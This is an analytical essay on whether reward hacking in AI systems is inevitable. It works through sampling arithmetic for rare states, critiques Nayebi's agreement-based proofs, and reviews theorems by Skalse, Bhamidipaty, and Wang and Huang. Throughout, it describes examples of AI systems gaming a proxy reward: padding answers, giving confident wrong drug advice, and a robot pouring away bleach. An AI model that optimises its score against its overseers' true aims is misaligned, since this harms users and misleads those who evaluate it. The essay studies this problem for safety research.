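# Finite data and reward hacking: must rare states go wrong, and is targeted oversight enough?

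## What a finite sample shows about rare states

Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises the score its developers train it on while doing worse at what they want it to do. In a mild case, a program pads its summaries because the people grading it tend to give long ones higher marks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward (the score) leads to poor performance on the true reward (the aim).

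One suspected cause of reward hacking is a shortage of data. People can judge only so many examples of a system's behaviour, and the system later meets situations that nobody judged, where the score may be wrong. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that reward hacking is therefore "globally inevitable" in large task spaces, and that overseers should concentrate on the parts where failure would be dangerous. Is reward hacking inevitable? And if overseers concentrate on the dangerous parts, is the harm they leave uncovered small enough to accept? Both answers depend on what a sample can show about things too rare to appear in it, which is mostly a matter of elementary probability.

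### An assistant trained on ratings

Developers typically train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gather a large set of prompts, have the assistant write two answers to each, and ask people which answer is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score any answer. Finally, they adjust the assistant by trial and error so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

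A *state* is a situation the assistant can be in, made up of the prompt, the conversation so far, and whatever its tools (such as a search engine or a database) have returned. The *task space* is the set of all states a task can present, and D is the number of states in it. The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each state.

The *true reward* is what the overseers want, whether or not anyone has measured it, and the *proxy reward* is the reward model's score. A *divergence* is a disagreement between them in some state, even if the policy never exploits it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count a proxy as misspecified when it ranks answers in a different order from the true reward. A reward model that scored every answer ten points too high would do no harm, but it would do harm if it scored a confident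 wrong answer above a cautious right one.

*Coverage* is how well the rated conversations represent the states that the policy will reach. It depends on how many conversations there are and where they come from. A hundred thousand rated conversations with students doing homework give poor coverage for an assistant later used in a hospital, and another hundred thousand from the same students would barely help.

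### The chance of missing a state

Suppose, generously, that the developers draw their rated conversations independently from the same stream that the assistant will meet in use. A state of probability p fails to turn up in any one draw with probability 1 − p. It fails to turn up in n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

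The state should appear np times on average, so the chance of missing it depends on the product np.

Suppose a user asks the assistant whether two particular medicines can be taken together, and a lab report in the tool output shows that the user's kidneys are failing. If this happens in one conversation in a million and the developers have 100,000 rated conversations, then np is 0.1 and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so there is about a 90% chance that no rater sees the case. Reducing that chance to 5% would take np ≈ 3, or three million rated conversations, and even then the reward model would have only about three examples to learn from.

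The assistant's users supply far more draws than its raters did. Over a billion uses, the one-in-a-million state should come up about 1,000 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly multiplies query volume by the failure probability found in testing to get an expected number of failures. The 1,000 here counts encounters with the state, which need not be failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, compared with hundreds to thousands in a typical evaluation set.

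| Probability of the state | Chance that 100,000 draws miss it | Expected meetings in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 1 |

A state that occurs more often than about 3 times in 100,000 will probably appear in the sample, and one that occurs less often than about once in a billion will probably not come up in this much use. Between those limits, a 30,000-fold range, a state can easily be missing from the ratings but present in the traffic.

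### What a clean record shows

In practice, developers don't know the failure rate p. They have a test record, often with no failures, and want to know how high p could still be. The same formula can be solved for the p at which n draws would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So n draws without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

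In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use the rule of three, at a time when some were reporting keyhole operations with no complications. They give the rule for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 such operations and never cut a bile duct can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 1 in 100.

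The same arithmetic applies to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model does harm on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is big enough for that harm rate but far too small for much lower ones. For example, 520 prompts with no harmful output are 0.77 times as likely from a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts as from one that does harm once in 2,000, so that result is hardly any evidence of which rate is correct.

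For the assistant, 100,000 conversations without a failure put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, since 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the clean record is consistent with either outcome. The record is weaker evidence if the draws are not independent, or if they come from a different distribution than the one the assistant will face. For example, a test set of 520 prompts that reword the same 50 requests provides closer to 50 independent draws than 520.

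### How much is missing altogether

An overseer may also want to estimate the total probability of all the states missing from the sample, called the *unseen mass*. A simple estimate is the number of states that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it largely to Alan Turing.

Suppose the developers sort 10,000 rated conversations by subject and find 400 subjects that occur just once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 400/10,000, or 4%, so about one new conversation in 25 will be on a subject that no rater has seen. The estimate works because the next conversation should behave much like one drawn at random from the 10,000. The drawn conversation's subject is missing from the rest exactly when it is one of the 400, which has a 4% chance of happening.

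The estimate is good for the total probability of most unseen states together, but useless for a single very rare state. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites a known bound on the estimate's error, which for n conversations is of order 1/√n (ignoring logarithmic factors) whatever the distribution. The bound is around one percentage point at 10,000 conversations and shrinks to one in a million only at around a trillion.

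These results also depend on how finely one sorts conversations into kinds. Almost every long conversation is unique word for word, so if each distinct wording counts as its own kind, the unseen mass is always close to 100%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid this problem by counting only failures and letting the developer decide what makes a failure new. For instance, a failure might count as new if no existing fix would deal with it. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next use brings a new kind of failure. The developer can check that limit after every test and stop testing once it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee.

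Li and colleagues also prove that this chance never rises as testing goes on, and that it tends to zero if the possible outputs are countable. But the number of tests alone gives no useful upper bound on the chance, so the developer also has to look at what the tests found. For any number of tests n, some distribution has so many rare failures that the part still unseen after n tests has a probability close to 1.

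In an extreme case, each conversation is described by forty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child, whether a medicine comes up, or whether a tool has returned an error. That makes 2^40 possible states, about 1.1 trillion. If all are equally likely, a million sampled conversations cover at most a million of them, and more than 99.9999% of the probability is unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is also near 100%, because a sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one repeated pair.

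### Unseen is not the same as wrong

Models generalise from judged cases to unjudged ones. Although each of the trillion states is rare, most are ordinary combinations of ordinary things. If the reward model were wrong in every unseen state, an assistant with those forty features would have learnt nothing useful about almost every request it received, and real assistants do much better than that.

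How far generalisation can be trusted depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. That 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because it follows from a rule, and a model that has learnt the rule can get the comparison right without having seen those numbers. An arbitrary fact, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, follows from no rule. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under some regularity conditions, a language model whose probabilities match real frequencies must make up arbitrary facts at roughly the Good–Turing rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of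 birthdays wrong. The same model will seldom misspell a word, because spelling has patterns it can learn.

These results concern models trained only to predict text. Later training on human ratings can reduce the errors. The results apply to reward models only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. A reward model can learn the rule "Don't insult the user" from a few thousand ratings and apply it across a trillion states. But if it has never seen a certain hospital's private abbreviation, it has no basis for inferring whether the abbreviation means once a day or four times a day, because the meaning is arbitrary.

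The kidney patient is an intermediate case. Raters may have rated "see a doctor now" highly in enough other emergencies for the reward model to score that answer highest here too, in which case the missing data did no harm. Or they may have favored full and confident answers so consistently that the reward model scores one of those highest instead. We can't tell which happened from the formula for absence, (1 − p)^n.

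### Four steps from missing data to harm

For missing data to cause serious harm, four things have to be true of the same state:

1. It is **unseen**: no rater judged a case like the kidney patient's.
2. The proxy is **wrong** there: the reward model scores a confident "yes, take both" above "call your doctor first".
3. The policy **reaches** it: the conversation occurs in use, and the assistant answers as its training taught it to.
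4. The result is **costly**: the user takes both medicines and ends up in hospital, where in a cooking conversation the same overconfidence might have spoilt a sauce.

The expected harm per use from missing data is the sum of q(s) × c(s) over all states that are both unseen and wrong, where q(s) is the chance that one use takes the assistant into state s and c(s) is the harm from what it then does. As an invented example, suppose the unseen mass is 4%, the proxy is wrong in one in 1,000 of the conversations that reach unseen states, and one in 10,000 of those wrong conversations ends in severe harm. A billion uses then lead to about four severe harms. If one in ten of the wrong conversations ends in severe harm instead, a billion uses lead to about 4,000. The unseen mass is 4% in both cases, so an overseer who knows only that figure knows rather little about the danger.

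### Reaching a state by chance or by search

That calculation assumed that the assistant encounters the wrong states about as often as they occur in the stream of conversations. This is reasonable when users bring the state with them, as the kidney patient does. The state then arrives by chance, so q(s) equals p and the harm is proportional to the state's probability.

Training can break that link, because it favours high scores. A state includes the assistant's own earlier words and the results of its tool calls, so the policy partly determines which states it reaches. Suppose that, before training, the assistant reaches a state that is wrongly given a high reward once in a million conversations, so ordinary sampling would almost never draw it. If each round of training doubles the odds of reaching that state, twenty rounds multiply them by 2^20, a little over a million, and the assistant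 then reaches it in about half of its conversations.

The doubling is a toy example. The real process is slower because the penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour counteracts it, and because training must encounter the state, or a similar one that also scores well, before it can reinforce anything. Still, the tendency is familiar. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a learned reward over a space with many dimensions may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them. Their example is a cleaning robot whose success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, that correlation fails because it can score by pouring the bleach away. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs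 that were thinly represented in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable.

Calling a failure "hacking" also requires search. An assistant that meets a badly scored state by chance and answers badly has made an ordinary generalisation error. Reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues define it, requires something that pushes the proxy up while the true reward goes down. The expression (1 − p)^n gives only the probability that a sample misses a rare state, so an argument from sample size alone needs a further premise to conclude that reward hacking occurs.

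## Nayebi's argument that reward hacking is globally inevitable

Nayebi connects sample size to reward hacking through a model in which agents with different beliefs exchange messages until they roughly agree. The model involves no training, and the theorems give the number of samples or messages the agents need.

### Alignment as reaching agreement

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that honest, rational agents who start from the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If their opinions on a topic are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), the opinions must be equal. The theorem doesn't establish how long the agents have to talk to reach agreement. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that a conversation of reasonable length is enough for approximate agreement. Nayebi extends the model to many topics and many agents,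 and lets the agents start from different probabilities.

Five quantities describe a problem in this model:

- **M** is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy. Each objective is a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1.
- **N** is the number of agents, some human and some AI.
- **D** is the number of states in the task space.
- **ε** is the tolerance, meaning the largest gap between two agents' expected scores that still counts as agreement.
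- **δ** is the failure probability, meaning how often a pair of agents may miss that tolerance.

An agent's expected score is the average of f over the states it still considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi connects this to the training of chat assistants by treating raters and models as the agents, and their preferences, ratings and safety flags as the messages.

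Each agent begins with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives the states before it learns anything. If each agent has a single prior, the *prior distance* ν between two agents is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. Suppose a rater expects the patient with failing kidneys in one conversation in a million, while the assistant gives that state zero probability and adds the millionth to some ordinary state. The priors differ by a millionth on each of two states, so ν is two millionths.

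If the agents share a prior, ν is zero, and the number of messages they need depends on N, ε and δ but not on D. A larger task space therefore requires more messages only when the agents start with different priors.

### The sampling bound

Nayebi's Proposition 5 is about agents with limited computing power. An agent of this kind can't calculate exactly what another agent expects, so it draws samples from the other's prior, arranges them in a branching tree and works out its messages from the tree. Nayebi calls this a sampling-tree protocol. For any such protocol, the proposition states, there is a task and a pair of agents at least ν apart for whom the protocol needs on the order of 1/ν samples before anyone sends a message. ("On the order of" means up to a constant factor.)

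Suppose two priors are identical except that the first gives a *needle state* probability ν/2, while the second gives it zero and adds the ν/2 to a common state. The formula for absence gives a chance of about e^(−nν/2) that n samples from the first prior all miss the needle state. When n is much smaller than 1/ν, this chance is close to 1, so the samples almost always look just like samples from the second prior. The agent needs roughly 1/ν samples to tell the two priors apart.

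Nayebi then chooses a prior in which ν is about e^(−D), so the number of samples is of order e^D. For D = 100, that is about 2.7 × 10^43 samples. A computer drawing a billion samples a second would need about 6 × 10^16 times the age of the universe to draw that many.

A task space of 100 states is tiny, though, and the huge number comes entirely from the choice of prior. If the 100 states were equally likely, it would take about 520 draws on average to see them all. The agents in this part of the model can also evaluate the objective at any state, so each agent could score all 100 states with 100 evaluations, although this would not tell the agents each other's priors.

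### The communication bound

Proposition 3 removes the limit on computing power and counts the bits the agents exchange. If the agents can communicate in any way, the best lower bound Nayebi proves is of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, which does not depend on D unless the number of objectives grows with D. A bound that depends on D requires further conditions on what the agents know and how they communicate.

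One condition is that any two states must be connected by exactly one chain of states in which, for each neighbouring pair, some agent can't tell the two apart at the start. Another condition limits how much a message can reveal. Each bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor β, so if β is 3, a two-bit message can change it by at most a factor of 9. Nayebi regards this limit as mild, since people and models usually revise their beliefs gradually. Finally, the agents must reach a common prior by solving a particular set of equations before they settle the objective.

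Under these conditions, and with at least two objectives and more than two states for each, some choice of scores and priors forces the agents to exchange at least on the order of

MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] bits.

The assistant with forty yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion states. If one rater and one model discuss two objectives from priors at distance 1, the term containing D is 8.8 trillion bits, leaving aside the unknown constant. That is about a terabyte, which two computers could exchange in an afternoon over a fast connection, but a rater giving one yes-or-no judgement a second would take about 280,000 years.

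The needle state adds almost nothing to this bound. If ν is e^(−D), the term Dν becomes De^(−D), which is about 4 × 10^(−42) for D = 100. This leaves MN² log(1/ε), the same as in the bound without D. For a task with 100 states, the two results compare as follows.

| Prior distance ν | Sampling bound, order 1/ν | Term Dν in the communication bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 50 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 10 |
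| 1/100 | 100 | 1 |
| e^(−100) | 2.7 × 10^43 | 4 × 10^(−42) |

The two numbers in each row multiply to D, so one can be very large only when the other is small. The agents need a lot of sampling when their beliefs differ only on something very rare, and a lot of communication when their beliefs differ broadly across a large task space.

### From expensive agreement to reward hacking

Neither reward hacking nor a policy that optimises a reward appears in any of the propositions. The claim of inevitability appears in the abstract and in the discussion, where Nayebi writes that reward hacking "arises unavoidably from finite sampling" by Proposition 5, and that by Proposition 3 it happens even to agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi posted the same abstract to an archive of complexity-theory reports in November 2025, and still cited the two propositions together for the claim in a June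 2026 talk. But Proposition 3 is a separate result about agents whose beliefs differ a lot. It can't extend the needle result to agents with unlimited computing power, because its dependence on D disappears for those agents.

The propositions establish the first of the four steps from missing data to harm. In the needle construction, a sample of any feasible size almost certainly leaves the needle **unseen**.

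It is a further assumption that the proxy is wrong there. In the model, all the agents share one score f for each objective, with no separate proxy and true reward. We can read a proxy into it by letting the state include whatever facts decide which answer is right. An AI agent's expected score is then its estimate of the reward, and a large gap between this and a well-informed rater's estimate is a divergence. This reading seems fair and fits how Nayebi maps the model onto ratings. But it still doesn't follow that an agent's estimate is far from the rater's because the agent has never sampled the needle.

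The model also doesn't show that a policy **reaches** the needle, since the agents only exchange messages and update their beliefs. The abstract refers to "rare high-loss states", but nothing in Proposition 5 gives the needle a **high loss**.

The claim that reward hacking is inevitable also needs a qualification about resources. Nayebi proves that agents with unlimited computing power always reach agreement, after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Agents with limited computing power also reach agreement, but the time they need can grow exponentially with D. The lower bounds show that agreement can require more resources than anyone could supply.

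For two agents of limited power discussing one objective, with the very loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi calculates a number of steps far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. This figure does not support a stronger conclusion than the one above, because it is an upper bound. That many steps would be enough for one particular protocol, and a better protocol might need far fewer. The agents in this example also share a prior, so it contains no needle.

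Nayebi defends the whole approach on the grounds that the agents in the model are ideal, meaning rational, cooperative and honest. If agreement is inefficient even for them, we should expect it to be at least as hard for real people and real models. That is a good argument for a given problem, but the lower bounds are about the worst problem someone can construct. A real task might be much easier, and imperfect agents might then manage it.

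The talk also makes a stronger claim, that there are no globally unhackable reward functions. This has the same gap between "some" and "all", because the propositions state only that hard scores and priors exist, not that every score is hard. If f is 1/2 in every state, for example, all the agents expect 1/2 whatever their priors, so they agree before anyone speaks. That objective is useless, but it shows that the theorems can't cover every reward function. Nayebi accepts that structure matters, and concludes that alignment is tractable in principle if people limit their objectives and exploit the structure of the task.

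### Whether agreement needs the needle

The agreement criterion allows a gap of ε, and larger gaps with probability δ, so it can be met even when a sufficiently rare state goes wrong.

Suppose two agents have the same information but priors ν apart. Let C be the set of states that fit what they know, P(C) its probability under the first agent's prior, and d the part of ν that comes from states in C. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two expected scores differ by at most d/P(C). This can exceed ε only if P(C) is less than d/ε. Adding up all the sets C in which the gap could exceed ε gives a total probability of less than ν/ε. So if

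ν ≤ εδ,

the agents are more than ε apart with probability below δ, and they count as agreeing. Agents with different private information may still need to talk, but their different priors are no longer an obstacle.

With both tolerances at 1%, εδ is one in 10,000. A prior distance of e^(−D) is already smaller than that in a task with ten states. In any larger task, the needle is too rare to affect the agreement the agents are trying to reach, so the enormous effort of finding it doesn't help them.

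Nayebi's Proposition 2, a weaker communication bound, rules out this situation by requiring δ < ν/2. Proposition 5 has no such condition. Applying it to a needle with D = 100 would limit the agents' allowed failure probability to about 2 × 10^(−44). It seems best to read the exponential bound as the amount of communication needed if the agents demand near-certainty, or if they insist on a common prior down to the last state before discussing anything else.

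By the same calculation, agreement in Nayebi's sense can be easy to reach and still fail to protect the kidney patient. The rater and the assistant who disagree about that patient are only two millionths apart, well below one in 10,000, so they count as agreeing at 1% tolerances. Yet the state should come up about 1,000 times in a billion uses, and the assistant may get it wrong every time. Someone worried about rare disasters should find this more troubling than the needle.

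Nayebi answers that the framework can also model rare events, and discusses this in an appendix to the extended version of the paper. The framework allows this because the overseers choose f. They could score only catastrophes, or rescale f so that a catastrophe counts for 1 and ordinary mistakes for almost nothing, and then set a much smaller ε. They could also replace the average with a *risk measure* such as conditional value-at-risk, which at the 1% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. Nayebi leaves open whether agreeing on such a measure would take less communication than agreeing on the full average.

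These changes help with the kidney patient. If that case is among the worst 1%, its weight rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. They don't help with a state of probability e^(−100), whose weight rises only from about 4 × 10^(−44) to 4 × 10^(−42). Even if such a state killed all eight billion people alive, a billion uses a day for a century would give about 10^(−20) expected deaths.

### When a needle could still matter

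Those numbers assume that the state is as rare in use as in the prior. But a prior in Nayebi's model is an agent's belief, which can be badly wrong. An assistant might assign almost no probability to a state that occurs in hospitals every day. Samples from the assistant's prior would then rarely include that state, but sampling from hospital records instead would find it quickly, without needing e^D draws.

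Training could also make the state more common, because a policy may steer towards states with high scores. But a policy that searches by trial and error is also sampling, so it needs about e^100 attempts to find the state. It could get there much sooner by following rising scores, if the scores rose along the way, as they do for the robot that earns more reward the more bleach it pours out. Nayebi's construction doesn't include such a rise, and an argument that reward hacking will occur would have to add one.

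Having many needles wouldn't change much either. A task with D states has at most D needles, so if each has probability e^(−D), their total probability is at most De^(−D), which is only about 4 × 10^(−42) for D = 100. Ordinary rare states can add up to far more, as they do when the assistant's 1.1 trillion states are equally likely and almost all the probability is unseen. This case is better support for Nayebi's statement that finite samples under-cover rare states, because it needs no exponentially improbable states and its rare states do come up in use. The propositions still don't establish whether the reward model is wrong in those states.

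### Covering, shrinking and pretraining

Nayebi has conceded that overseers with enough resources to cover the whole task space uniformly could avoid reward hacking in this setting, but thinks the exponential dependence on D makes this very hard in practice. However, uniform coverage takes about D judgements, not e^D, so overseers could cover a task with 100 states in an afternoon. The serious obstacle is that D grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles D, so forty features would require about 1.1 trillion judgements.

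One reader of Nayebi's work said the next question is when D can be made small in practice, and suggested describing the world by a few summary variables that carry the relevant information. Nayebi agreed, and the advice in the June 2026 talk is to "compress" the state space. This could greatly reduce the number of states, since 1,024 are enough if only ten of the forty features affect the right answer.

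It is hard to know which ten to keep. If the developers choose them by looking at the rated conversations, they may well drop kidney function, because it made no difference to any rating they collected. The kidney patient then shares a state with healthy people who ask the same question, and the task space looks fully covered. Compression is safe if the developers learn what matters from another source, such as a pharmacist, but inferring it from the same finite sample can bring back the original problem in a form that is harder to notice.

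The same reader also proposed shrinking the task space by having the agent follow rules about its next action instead of weighing distant consequences, so that fewer facts about the world would matter. Nayebi replied that the safety objectives in a companion paper already work in this way. One of them, for instance, checks whether the next action can be reversed. The reader accepted this as a formal matter, but thought it would be hard to get a real AI system to be so short-sighted about its safety objectives. (Nayebi's more general remedy is to concentrate oversight on the *safety-critical slices* of the task space.)

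Another objection concerned pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The objector argued that although human values may be complicated, if a model can work out almost all of them from that text, people need only send a short message afterwards pointing to what it has learnt. Nayebi answered that the lower bound still applies, because a short message is enough only if the same ambiguities were resolved during pretraining, so developers just supply the bits earlier. The objector agreed, but estimated that a pretraining set of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) contains about 10^15 bits, and pointed out that some bits are much easier to supply than others.

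I think the objector has the stronger argument about how hard the bits are to obtain, because Proposition 3 only counts them. A rater would need hundreds of thousands of years to supply the 8.8 trillion bits in the example above, but they are less than 1% of the objector's figure. The comparison is rough, since most text has nothing to do with the objective, and a model that has read about human values doesn't necessarily act on them.

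Text also covers rare states better than a random sample of conversations does, because people write about dangers far more often than they meet them. A patient with failing kidneys may appear in one conversation in a million, but pharmacology textbooks have whole chapters on such patients, and a model trained on them may be able to answer correctly even if no rater ever judged the case.

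## Inevitability results that do not depend on sample size

Nayebi's argument depends on what a finite sample leaves out. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from premises that don't involve samples, and some of their results hold even if overseers have judged every state.

### Pairs of rewards that never conflict

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards by how they rank policies by value, which is the total reward a policy earns on average. Two rewards are *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the value under the first reward and lowers it under the second. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*.

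Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same value, so a system can't learn anything from it. *Equivalent* rewards put all policies in the same order, so optimising one also optimises the other. Developers would like something in between, such as a proxy that ignores some of the distinctions in the true reward but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

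Skalse and colleagues prove that no such proxy exists if the set of available policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. The set of all randomized policies meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose value is within some small margin of the best possible, so developers can't avoid the problem by considering only good policies.

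For example, suppose a user who asks an assistant a medical question can get a right answer, a referral to a pharmacist, or a wrong answer. The true values of these outcomes are 3, 2 and 0, while the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. It undervalues referrals but ranks the outcomes correctly.

Suppose the assistant is unsure of the answer. It can refer the user or give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Answering instead of referring raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 but lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.8. If the answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is 3p under both measures, so the same thing happens for any p between 1/3 and 2/3. When p is just above 1/3, answering lowers the average true reward by almost 1.

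The error in this example doesn't depend on missing data. Even if raters compared the three outcomes a million times and always chose the better one, their choices would fit the scores 3, 1 and 0 as well as 3, 2 and 0. To expose the error, they would have to compare a referral with a gamble.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) gives a second proof of the theorem, with a simple geometric interpretation. At any policy, there is a direction of small changes to the probabilities that increases each reward fastest. If this direction differs between the two rewards, some small change raises one and lowers the other. If the directions are always the same, the rewards are equivalent. The open set matters because it leaves room for a small change in any direction.

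### When there are only finitely many policies

Skalse and colleagues also describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, the robot has eight policies. Among these, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

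Even the first owner's proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot used to clean only the kitchen, and now cleans only the attic half the time and nothing the other half. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite set of policies has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two policies have different *visit counts*. A policy's visit counts are the average number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs a stronger condition, which is that the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, do not all lie on one line.

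The value of a policy is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so if the policies' visit counts lie on one line, the value under any reward rises along it, falls along it or stays constant. A proxy is then equivalent to the true reward, opposed to it, or trivial. Two policies always lie on one line, so the useful proxy that the original theorem guaranteed does not exist for them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard this as a minor oversight, because most finite sets of policies meet the stronger condition.

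The corrected theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the developers' own proxy may still be hackable, like the reward for cleaning only the attic.

It is also unclear how the theorems apply to language models. A model with a trillion adjustable weights can't vary its behaviour independently in every possible conversation, because there are far more conversations than weights. Its policies therefore don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of policies without an open set allow useful unhackable proxies. This isn't very reassuring, since the medical assistant can hack its reward by adjusting just one probability, that of gambling instead of referring.

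### Hackable pairs that do little harm

Whether a pair is hackable doesn't depend on how much true reward could be lost. If the reward model scored a referral at 1.99 instead of 1, the pair would still be hackable, but switching from a referral to a gamble with a higher proxy reward would lose less than 0.01 true reward.

The definition also does not account for how likely training is to find a given policy. It counts policies with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, but as Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

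Bhamidipaty and colleagues take account of the size of differences in policy value in their work on *world models*, a system's predictions of what its actions will lead to. They ask whether a world model can rate one policy higher by more than ε when the other is really better by more than ε. This is impossible if the model's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the true value, because the errors on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2ε. The same argument applies to a proxy reward.

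Small errors in a world model accumulate over a long plan. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the predicted probabilities for any action are off by at most δ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event). Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no reversal larger than ε can occur if the system plans fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead. If δ is one in 10,000 and ε is 1, the limit is about 100 steps.

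The guarantee depends on the worst prediction in any state, however rare. One badly predicted state makes δ large, and the overseers may never have seen that state. Missing data can therefore make a large reversal possible, though a small reversal can happen without it.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

Economists studied a related problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests covered. Some teachers went further, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils answers to statewide test questions to get a better performance rating.

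Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that offering no bonus can be best. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much attention the builder gives to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of that attention. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and an hour is equally tiring whatever the builder spends it on. Any bonus for punctuality would therefore draw all the builder's time away from detail. Under a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide those hours as the owner prefers.

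Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy and politeness, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation has only K dimensions, with K less than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact in a meaningful way.

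"Finite evaluation" here means that the evaluation has too few dimensions, however many examples the overseers have judged. For example, a million ratings of politeness do not measure accuracy.

Wang and Huang add an assumption about how the agent behaves. If dimension i matters to the overseers with weight w_i and the score rewards it with weight r_i, the agent acts as if its own weight were

λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i.

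For a dimension that the score leaves out, the first term is zero. λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger if the agent cares more about the score and less about what the overseers want. Effort on a dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns.

They prove that the agent puts less effort than the overseers want into every dimension the score leaves out, unless the ideal effort there is zero. For example, suppose there are two equally important dimensions, the score rewards only one of them, with r = w = 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort it gets. With 100 units of effort, the overseers want a 50–50 split. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it splits its effort 80–20. Total quality is then about 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99–1, and the loss is about 23%.

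The result is an equilibrium in the sense that the agent can't do better as measured by its own weights. Better optimisation won't fix the problem, because the agent already optimises perfectly.

### What the equilibrium result depends on

The distortion in Wang and Huang's result comes mainly from their added assumption that some qualities don't affect the score at all. The axioms, which they present as almost undeniable, don't produce it on their own. The second axiom allows the evaluation to be any function of quality, including a single number equal to the overseers' own total. That evaluation satisfies the axiom because it has only one dimension, yet an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the overseers wanted. The added assumption is often realistic, since overseers can't score a quality that they haven't thought of.

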